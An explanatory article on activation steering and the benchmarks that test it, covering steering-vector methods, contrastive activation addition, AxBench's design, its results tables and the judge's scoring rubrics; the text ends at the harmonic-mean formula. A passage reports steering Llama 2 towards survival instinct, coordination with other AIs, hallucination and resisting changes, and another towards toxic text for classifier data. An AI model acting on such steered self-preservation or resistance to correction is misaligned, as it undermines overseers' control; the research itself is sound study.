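# Benchmarks for activation steering on fine-grained concepts: how they work and what they measure

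## What is activation steering, and how was it first tested?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating text. A researcher picks a concept, such as cheerfulness, refusal, or the topic of weddings, finds a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to it, and shifts those states along that direction. The model's parameters and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers began studying the technique seriously in 2023, partly to control models with little computation and partly to test theories about how models represent concepts. The early tests were small and mostly encouraging, but later work found problems with them, and the benchmarks published since 2025 are largely attempts to test steering better.

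### Activations and the steering operation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in early steering experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to a token's vector from that vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running total is called the *residual stream*. Steering papers commonly take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model's intermediate values are called its *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

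Since every layer works by addition, an experimenter can add something too. Steering inserts one more term at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the activation at that layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength (papers also call it the factor, coefficient or multiplier), and h′ is what the next layer receives. A negative strength pushes the output away from the concept.

In one example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered a model towards talking about weddings. They ran two prompts through the model, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", and recorded the activations for each at one layer. They then subtracted the second set from the first to get the steering vector. The subtraction mostly cancels what the prompts share and leaves roughly the difference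 between talking about weddings and not. Next, they gave the model an unrelated opening, "I went up to my friend and said", and added the scaled vector at the same layer. Without steering, the model continued with an apology for being unable to help. With steering, it continued, "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season". This is clearly about weddings, but it is an unlikely thing to say to a friend. Steering is hard to score mainly because a model can express the concept without writing something sensible.

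### Where the vectors come from

A vector from one pair of prompts is noisy, because the prompts differ in more than the concept. The usual remedy is to average over many texts. *DiffMean*, short for difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

Incidental differences between the texts tend to cancel as the examples pile up, and the calculation involves no training.

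Principal component analysis can produce a steering vector using only texts about the concept. The vector is the direction along which the texts' activations vary most. This direction may have little to do with the concept, since texts about weddings, for example, might differ from each other mostly in tone or length.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell activations with the concept from activations without it, and its weights can also serve as a steering vector. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models towards true answers and compared two natural choices of direction, the probe's weights and the difference in means. The two can differ because the direction that best separates two groups of activations is not always the one that runs from the mean of one group to the mean of the other.

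A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Another language model then writes a short description of each feature. To steer, an experimenter finds a feature whose description matches the concept and adds that feature's direction to the model's activations. This requires no examples of the concept, but it depends on the description being accurate.

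The remaining approach trains the vector by gradient descent. The experimenter adds a trial vector, measures how probable the steered model makes a set of texts that express the concept, and adjusts the vector in small steps to raise that probability. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes a plain version of this, called "supervised steering vector", and introduces ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect and to induce the concept.

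Steering strengths are not comparable across methods or papers. Wu and colleagues rescale their DiffMean vectors to length one before multiplying by the strength, whereas other researchers keep the original length, so that a strength of 1 equals the difference between the average activations of the two sets of texts. Researchers also no longer rely only on fixed vectors. By October 2026, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had compared 23 methods and baselines, some of which use an auxiliary network to produce the intervention from a written description of the concept.

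### The rival methods

Prompting asks the model in words for the desired behaviour, such as cheerfulness, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Unlike steering, it requires no access to the model's internals. Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour and updates all of its parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lighter kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. It can require little training. For example, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) trained theirs for 30 steps on 400 sentences per concept.

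The main argument for steering is convenience. Yang and colleagues point out that prompting has no explicit mechanism for gradually increasing a behaviour, and that fine-tuning requires extra training and changes the model's parameters. Steering strength can take any value, and setting it to zero restores the original model. But these advantages matter little if a well-written prompt would have produced better text, and an experiment that compares steering only with the unsteered model can't show whether it would have.

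### Tests from 2023 and 2024

Turner and colleagues used a mix of measures typical of the time. For the wedding vector, they counted nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". At the best layer, more than 90% of steered outputs contained one of these words, against about 2% of unsteered outputs. For toxicity, they ran an automatic classifier over continuations of 1,000 prompts. Steering lowered the average toxicity of OPT, an openly available model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. The prompting baseline was more toxic than the unsteered model, at 0.200, and had a disfluency score of 54.3. OPT had no special training in following instructions, so this was a poor test of what prompting can do. Another classifier judged whether steered continuations of film reviews had switched sentiment. Like most steering papers, theirs also included tables of sample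 outputs, which show that an effect exists but not how often it occurs.

The test by Li and colleagues was stricter, though it covered only one concept. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and had the model both write its own answers and choose between given ones. Fine-tuned judge models rated each written answer for truth and informativeness. The main metric multiplied the two ratings so that a model could not score well by declining to answer every question. Steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

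Most of the later scrutiny fell on *contrastive activation addition*, introduced by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method is DiffMean with tightly matched examples. Each example is a question with two answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the target behaviour. The researchers append each letter in turn, record the activation at that letter, and average the difference between the two activations over all the examples. To steer the model, they add the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

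They tried this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, with seven behaviours and 50 test questions for each. The score was the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For the larger model, with a steering strength of 1 and a system prompt that asked for the behaviour, the results were these:

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering only | System prompt only | Both |
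|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring less, sooner) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

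Steering alone beat the system prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, and adding steering to the prompt helped on five. Sycophancy moved slightly in the wrong direction. These are good results for such a simple method, but the researchers chose the layer by its effect on the same test questions, which probably raised the scores a little. They also acknowledged that more work on the prompts might have made prompting alone more effective.

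Panickssery and colleagues also tested steering on free text. GPT-4 rated answers to 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour on a ten-point scale. In the smaller model, a steering strength of 1 raised corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 and myopic reward from 1.65 to 4.38, but left refusal at 4.62. Larger strengths damaged the writing, so the researchers restricted the range of strengths they used. To check general ability, they used questions from MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, cut down to two options each. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65.

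An average over 50 questions can hide cases where steering shifts answers in the wrong direction. If steering shifts 60 answers out of 100 by two units in the right direction and the other 40 by one unit in the wrong direction, the average is still +0.8. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about the opinions and personality a model expresses. For each question, they computed the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the other one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line and called its slope "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector makes the desired answer less likely, though it doesn't necessarily change the model's choice.

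In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. Answer labels were part of the reason. The vector worked better in some datasets when the matching answer was labelled B and in others when it was labelled A, and there were similar preferences between "Yes" and "No". These preferences appeared even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, and much of the variation remained unexplained after they accounted for labels. Datasets that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the problem depends more on the particular concepts, or the questions used to represent them, than on the particular models.

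A follow-up by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 such datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and varied the wording of the prompts used to create the vectors in seven ways. No wording was clearly best. About a third of all samples moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Each vector is the average of the activation differences between paired examples, and it steers well when those differences point in similar directions but represents them poorly when they scatter. Steering also worked less well on datasets whose positive and negative activations overlap along the steering direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports the same two predictors, which experimenters can check before relying on a vector.

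### From multiple choice to free text

Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, though they acknowledged that free text is the setting of real interest. Free text is hard to score objectively, and earlier work had found that results in the two settings generally agree. This is a reasonable argument for using multiple choice to study forty datasets at once, but a weaker one for believing any single result.

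Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, produced a case where a steered model's multiple-choice answer contradicted its open-ended answer. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a system prompt telling it never to let users change it, and applied the corrigibility vector at a strength of 2. When they asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone, with options (A) and (B), the model chose (A), agreeing to the change. When they asked the same question with the same vector but without the options, the model replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

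One sampled answer to one question shows only that this failure can happen, but there are good reasons to expect it. A multiple-choice score depends on a single token with two likely candidates, and contrastive activation addition builds its vector at that token's position. In a free answer, the model has to express the behaviour in its own words over dozens of tokens, rather than choose a prewritten answer.

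For a broader check, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write one continuation that matched each behaviour and one that opposed it. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each kind, focusing on cases where the unsteered model most favoured the opposing text. Li and colleagues' truthfulness intervention raised the likelihood of matching continuations by 0.08 on a normalised scale and lowered that of opposing ones by the same amount. The corrigibility vector lowered the likelihood of opposing continuations by 0.04, but also lowered that of matching ones by 0.01. The myopia vector had a similar effect. A score based only on the gap between the two kinds would have counted both vectors as successes, although neither made the desired text more likely. The researchers acknowledge that the test is limited because GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama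 might never produce sentences like them.

Reading the output can also mislead. In another example, the same team steered a model towards short-sighted choices, and it wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car. But at the point that determined the answer, the words "latter" (wait) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Another random seed could easily have given the opposite answer, so a fair test needs many samples per concept.

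Steering free text can also cause failures that a multiple-choice test can't reveal. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They made each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and tested 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths between −5 and 5. Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability. Toxicity hardly changed below a strength of about 2, and above that the text tended to degenerate into repeated toxic words.

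At high steering strengths, the summaries first began to include invented facts that suited the target. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment might report a happy event that the source never mentioned. At even higher strengths, the summaries degenerated into repetition. The invented facts are more worrying for test designers, because such a summary, if fluent, would pass both a sentiment classifier and a grammar check.

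The same study compared steering with prompting. For the news articles and the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Steering could therefore shift sentiment much further than the prompt, but it reduced text quality, which prompting did not. In larger models, steering and prompting gave about equal control. Using both at moderate strength gave the best trade-off. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same.

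### What a fair comparison needs

In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) observed that each new steering method tended to come with its own dataset, on which it did well, and that few papers tested their methods on datasets from other papers. Their recommendations included common benchmarks with clearly defined test sets and metrics.

A benchmark for steering on fine-grained concepts has to cover many concepts, because steerability varies so much between them that a ranking based on seven behaviours might not hold for others. Answers to questions about whether an AI would accept reprogramming are also weak evidence of whether steering can produce one narrow topic or a particular manner of speaking. The model should answer ordinary requests in its own words, and the test should score the quality of those same answers rather than rely on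 a separate exam. Macocco and colleagues note that MMLU tests factual recognition in a multiple-choice format, so it cannot measure changes in how a model writes, and that perplexity, the other usual check, can favour repetitive text.

Baselines need as much care as the new method. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the settings for their fine-tuning baseline. Turner and colleagues compared steering with a prompting baseline that worsened the results, and beating such a weak baseline is little evidence for steering. Wu and colleagues designed AxBench with these problems in mind. They used 500 concepts for each model layer they tested and compared steering with methods including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

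## How does AxBench compare steering methods?

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests whether a method can make a model's answers express a given concept (steering) and whether it can identify texts that contain the concept (detection). An experimenter can use the same vector for both, adding it to the activations to steer or measuring how strongly the activations already point along it to detect the concept. In the original results, prompting steered best, simple vector methods such as DiffMean detected concepts best, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly at both.

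### From a feature label to a dataset

AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of the features in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote each description from texts on which the feature was active, and the descriptions are listed on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Each layer has its own SAE, and AxBench samples 500 descriptions for each layer it tests.

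A description is only a phrase, while most steering methods need example texts, so AxBench has a language model write them. Suppose the description is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". The steps are:

1. **Genre.** The language model sorts the concept into text, code or mathematics. The bridge belongs under text, whereas a concept about closing brackets would probably go under code.
2. **Positive examples.** AxBench draws instructions of that genre from existing datasets, and the language model answers each one while working in the concept. If the instruction asks for ideas for a day out, the answer might suggest walking across the bridge at sunrise.
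3. **Negative examples.** These are answers to instructions from all three genres, with no concept to work in. They don't depend on the concept, so all the concepts can share them, which saves money.
4. **Hard negatives.** These appear only in the detection test. The language model lists words related to the concept, keeps the ones with several senses, and writes texts that use them in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, one text might describe a dentist fitting a bridge and another a game of bridge. A detector that had learned only to spot the word "bridge" would fail on both.

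Each concept gets 144 training examples and about 72 examples for the detection test. The number of test examples varies because some concepts yield fewer usable hard negatives. Wu and colleagues say that generating the data costs less than $0.01 per concept. This low cost also let them cover about 16,000 Gemma Scope features and release ReFT-r1 and DiffMean vectors at that scale.

Sharing the negatives means that a DiffMean vector for a code concept may partly point towards code in general. AxBench's positive and negative examples answer different instructions, and for a code concept they often differ in genre too. Averaging doesn't remove that consistent difference in genre. Panickssery and colleagues instead used matched pairs, in which the two texts were identical except for the answer letter.

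### The detection task

For detection, each method gives every token in a passage a score, and AxBench averages these into one score for the passage. With a steering vector, the score is the dot product of the token's activation and the vector. For the prompting baseline, a language model rates how much of the concept the passage contains.

The main metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over both models and all four layers, DiffMean scored 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, with no statistically significant difference between them. Prompting scored 0.929, and SAEs scored 0.695.

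These numbers are less impressive next to the bag-of-words baseline, which scored 0.914. This simple classifier uses only which words a passage contains, not their order or the model's activations. Vocabulary alone therefore separates most of the passages, despite the hard negatives, and a method can score close to the top without representing anything about the concept beyond the words associated with it. This is partly because a language model wrote the examples, and text written on request tends to repeat the same telling words. The low SAE score is more striking given how well this baseline performs.

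Balanced test sets can also make a detector look better than it would on ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. The researchers therefore added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the passages contained the concept. The ranking of the methods changed little, although SAEs and the two methods based on principal component analysis did noticeably worse.

### The steering task

AxBench tests steering on the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It steers the smaller model at layer 10 or 20 and the larger one at layer 20 or 31. AxBench uses these models because it needs labelled SAEs. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model, but there was no public list of descriptions for them.

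For each concept, AxBench samples 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of everyday user requests that researchers use to compare chat models. A method adds its vector at one of 14 strengths, and the model writes a reply of up to 128 tokens. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates the reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Yang and colleagues describe a small check in which the judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. AxBench uses five of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept and the other five to compute the score at that strength. A single concept's score is therefore based on five replies and means little by itself, but an average over 500 concepts is based on 2,500.

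In the bridge example, the instruction might ask how to wrap an awkwardly shaped present. The best reply would explain how to wrap it and bring in the Golden Gate Bridge, perhaps by comparing the ribbon to the bridge's cables. A reply that described San Francisco without explaining how to wrap the present would score zero for the instruction and therefore zero overall. A perfect wrapping guide that didn't mention the bridge would also score zero overall.

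For its prompting baseline, AxBench has a language model write a prompt for the concept and puts that prompt in front of the instruction. This baseline has no strength to adjust. The behavior requested in these prompts is almost exactly what the judge rewards. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed the same procedure, and its example prompt for baseball begins "You are a language model that must always incorporate the concept of baseball".

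This comparison is a fair test of which method is more useful. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that it can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions, but anyone choosing a method in practice has the same trained model and can write the same prompt. The comparison is a poor measure of how well a vector captures a concept.

### The original results

The table gives each method's average overall steering score (out of 2), its average detection score, and its steering score at each layer. SSV is the plain supervised steering vector. LAT (linear artificial tomography) applies principal component analysis to differences between pairs of activations. SAE uses the sparse autoencoder feature whose description supplied the concept. SAE-A uses the same autoencoder but picks the feature that best separates the labelled training examples.

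| Method | Steering average | Detection average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
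| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

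A reply that gets no zeros scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five out of six SAE-steered replies failed completely on at least one of the three ratings. For DiffMean, at least three out of four did. Both methods used the steering strength that had worked best for each concept on the other half of the instructions.

Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while no single-vector method gained much. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698) but fell far behind on the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a larger model is usually better at following an unusual instruction, and a fixed vector doesn't obviously benefit from that.

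Scores also depend on the layer being steered. Between layers 20 and 31 of the larger model, ReFT-r1's score dropped by 0.229 and DiffMean's halved. Prompting doesn't involve a layer, so its two scores for the same model should differ only because the concepts and sampled replies differ. They differ by only 0.033 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean both scored higher at the earlier layer in each model, but AxBench tested only two layers per model, so either method might score higher at an untested layer.

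Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model, and its average isn't comparable with those of the other methods. LoReFT, the best of the fine-tuning baselines, leaves the model's parameters frozen and trains a small edit to the activations, which would count as activation steering under a broad definition. Unlike a steering vector, the edit can span several directions and depends on the activation it changes. AxBench therefore gives good evidence that adding one fixed vector works less well than prompting, but weaker evidence about interventions on activations in general. The public leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain is titled "Rank-1 steering" and leaves out LoReFT.

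A method can also get a high average by doing very well on a few concepts and failing on the rest. AxBench therefore compares each method with the SAE concept by concept. At every layer, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean won more of these comparisons than they lost, so their lead doesn't come from a handful of easy concepts.

### How ReFT-r1 works

ReFT-r1 stands for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, where rank 1 means that it learns a single direction, w, to serve for both detection and steering.

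During training, the method first computes a detection score for each token i in the text:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

Here hᵢ is the token's activation, and the score is positive only if the activation points at least partly along w. The method then takes the k highest scores in the text, averages them to get a single number m, and adds that amount of the vector to every activation:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m × w

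Finally, it measures how probable the altered model finds the training text and adjusts w to reduce this loss:

loss = −log P(text, given the altered activations) + λ × (sum of the aᵢ outside the top k)

The first term favours a direction that makes the model more likely to write text containing the concept. The strength of steering during training depends on the detection scores, so w has a strong effect only if some tokens' activations already point along it. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises detection scores on all the other tokens, which favours a vector that responds to only a few tokens. Wu and colleagues call the method weakly supervised because nobody has to mark which tokens express the concept. After training, ReFT-r1 works like any other steering vector, and the experimenter chooses the strength.

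In the bridge example, the top tokens would ideally be the ones that name or describe the bridge. If the direction responded strongly to those tokens but did not make such words more likely, the first term would stay high. If it made such words more likely but responded to no tokens in the text, m would be zero and the method would add nothing.

The plain supervised steering vector (SSV) trains on the first term alone, without detection scores, and its steering score is 0.026, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1. The researchers suggest that learning both tasks jointly may be the key to better steering. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because they also fixed the length of the ReFT-r1 vector at one and left the SSV's length free. They had found SSV hard to use for steering when they constrained its length, so some of its failure may come from how its vectors respond to rescaling.

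ReFT-r1 also did better than the other vectors across the whole range of steering strengths, with the highest concept score at any given instruction score. For every method, increasing the strength lowered the instruction score. At later layers it also raised the concept score more or less steadily, while at earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell.

### Why good detectors can steer badly

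AxBench's results show that a vector can detect a concept reliably without being good at producing it. DiffMean, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were practically tied at detection, but their steering scores were 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543 respectively.

SAE-A shows more clearly that better detection does not necessarily improve steering, because it keeps the SAE method and changes only the choice of feature. Choosing the feature by how well it detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

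Detection uses the vector to read an activation that the model has already computed, so any consistent trace of the concept is enough. Steering changes the activation, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with that change. For instance, a feature might be active whenever a text mentions a bridge without making the model more likely to mention one next.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws this distinction for individual SAE features. Input features respond to a concept in the text, while output features affect what the model writes. Most features are mainly one or the other. Selection by detection score favours input features, which would explain why SAE-A steers no better than SAE. Selecting features by their effect on the output instead nearly tripled the SAE steering scores.

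Steering success may also depend on how a concept's direction relates to the step that turns activations into token scores. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of two-way concepts and found that difference-in-means vectors worked where the concept lined up with this output step. The family about continents had a peak alignment score of 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts about odd and even numbers had peak scores below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. A simple steering vector can therefore fail on a concept even when a flexible enough classifier can find it in the activations. The alignment score may predict less in AxBench, because this experiment measured the probabilities of particular answers, while a concept in AxBench has to persist through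 a whole paragraph of free text.

A direction that detects a concept well can even steer the output away from it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found this in 15 combinations of model and concept, although the directions pointed towards the positive examples. Flipping the sign of the affected directions improved steering by up to 138% in the method that Li and colleagues had used for truthfulness.

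A more controlled experiment supports AxBench's ranking of DiffMean above the linear probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a family of related directions in three models. In all six main combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best lay closer to the difference in means than the one that best detected the concept. A sweep over layers gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases for truthfulness and sentiment. A third concept, "unknown", which concerns questions the model can't answer, was a partial exception because the probe steered almost as strongly as the difference in means in two of the three models.

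*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.20 between detection and control directions across four models, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. It concludes that cosine similarity describes the gap between detection and control but does not predict how steerable a behaviour is. An experimenter still has to steer the model and read its output to find out whether a detector will steer it.

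The same question arises for entire autoencoders, which researchers often judge by how interpretable their features are. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and compared their interpretability with their steering performance on AxBench. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, this work suggests some correlation between the two, most clearly for one kind of SAE at high sparsity. This is compatible with the SAE-A result, since interpretability can be a rough guide for choosing an autoencoder even if it is a bad way to choose a feature for a particular concept.

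### What the concept list favours

All these scores depend on which concepts are tested, and AxBench took its concepts from an automatic labelling system. Such labels tend to describe the words on which a feature is active and to miss more abstract patterns. The researchers acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by filtering the features. One of the remaining concepts, which *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses as an example, is "words related to sensory experiences and physical interactions". This describes vocabulary as much as a concept, and it is vague enough that a recipe or a walking route might contain such words without any steering.

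People often want to use steering to change how a model answers. In their summary for a general audience, Wu and colleagues give the examples of avoiding spoilers, speaking politely and explaining ideas at a child's level, which make sense for almost any request. Most concepts in AxBench, however, are closer to topics, and a topic usually fits only some requests. A method's score on AxBench is therefore weak evidence of how well it would make a model polite.

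AxBench widens this mismatch by taking its steering instructions from Alpaca-Eval whatever the concept, even though it matches the training examples to the concept's genre. Most of the instructions are therefore unrelated to the concept. For example, the model has to work the Golden Gate Bridge into advice about presents, or a piece of programming syntax into an answer about history. One advantage is that an unsteered model would rarely mention the bridge, so a high concept score usually reflects the steering method. But the benchmark therefore largely rewards skill at inserting an unrelated subject.

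Prompting is probably better suited than steering to including a concept in an answer about something else. A model prompted to mention the bridge can answer the question first and then add a sentence about the bridge. A fixed vector pushes towards the bridge throughout the answer, including the parts that should be about something else. If the instructions left more room for the concept, for example by asking for a short story, dwelling on it would harm the steered model's answer less. The gap between the methods might be smaller, though AxBench's results can't show by how much.

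AxBench's concept list helps SAEs because every concept began as the description of an SAE feature, so each one nominally has a matching feature. The list also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, since a description may be wrong or cover only part of what its feature does. Supervised methods avoid this problem because they learn from examples written to fit the description.

There are other possible reasons for the weak SAE results. On the smaller model, the researchers used SAEs trained on the version without instruction training, because no others were available. This probably isn't the main problem, since the SAE scores on the larger model were just as low. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that AxBench used the SAEs that Neuronpedia had already labelled, which are not very sparse (many features are active at once). But in their own experiments, both sparser and less sparse SAEs could steer.

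Their results suggest that the problem was the feature labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and screened the features for their effect on the output. With these features, SAEs came close to the LoRA baseline but still fell short of prompting. The original SAE score therefore partly measures the quality of the automatic descriptions.

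A fixed list also suits some methods better than others. DiffMean or ReFT-r1 can learn a vector for any concept that someone can write examples of, but an unsupervised method may not find features for the concepts on the list. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore dropped the fixed list and tested an SAE and a rival unsupervised method on the concepts each had found. It kept AxBench's scoring as far as possible. As a control, the researchers also trained DiffMean vectors for both sets of concepts. If one set is easier, DiffMean should score higher on it.

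## How are the scores combined and the steering strength chosen?

Apart from the steering method, AxBench's overall scores depend on how the three ratings are combined and which steering strength is used. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the ratings for each reply, and they choose a strength for each concept using separate instructions from those used for the final scores. Many later papers use AxBench's ratings but change one or both of these decisions, so two scores on the same 0-to-2 scale can measure different things.

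### What the judge rates

AxBench's judge reads each reply in three separate calls, each with its own rubric:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | What the judge should ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Absent | Present, but slight or awkward | Fully and naturally present | Grammar, coherence, overall quality |
| Instruction | Unrelated to the request | Loosely related | Clearly related | Grammar, coherence, how informative the reply is |
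| Fluency | Unnatural, unreadable or repetitive | Readable, with errors or awkward phrasing | Natural throughout | Relevance, completeness, how informative the reply is |

Wu and colleagues found that a single combined prompt didn't work, because the judge passed replies that followed the instruction but lacked the concept. This is a serious problem in a steering test because an unsteered model already writes fluent, relevant replies, so a lenient judge would give a good score to a method that does nothing. In a separate call for the concept, the judge scores only the concept.

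None of the three ratings measures whether the reply is true. A reply that gives bad advice can still get full marks if it is fluent, stays on topic and strongly expresses the concept.

Scores also depend on the details of the rubric. AxBench cuts replies off at 128 tokens, and its rubrics describe them as sentence fragments. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, rewrote the rubrics for complete responses. Their fluency rubric doesn't penalize stopping mid-sentence, since the token limit causes it, but gives a zero for endlessly repeating a phrase. Their instruction rubric gives full marks to any reply that directly attempts the task, regardless of quality.

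Quality is hard to rate separately from the concept when the concept is itself a kind of bad answer. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rated replies from 0 to 100 for concept and for coherence. A fully coherent reply shows that the model clearly understood the question, with no hallucinations or confusion. They also rated replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model prompted to express each concept. Coherence averaged 91.65 for a professional tone, but 45.52 for apathy and 48.35 for self-deprecation. Some of the low-scoring replies may have been confused, but an apathetic reply could also lose coherence marks just for dismissing the question as unimportant.

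Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) had the same concern in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered models to produce toxic, sycophantic or unfaithful text as training examples for safety classifiers. Because a general quality score would have been lower for harmful text even when it was well written, they used a reward model (a model trained to score responses) that scores coherence separately.

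### The harmonic mean

For a reply with concept rating C, instruction rating I and fluency rating F, the overall score in AxBench is

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

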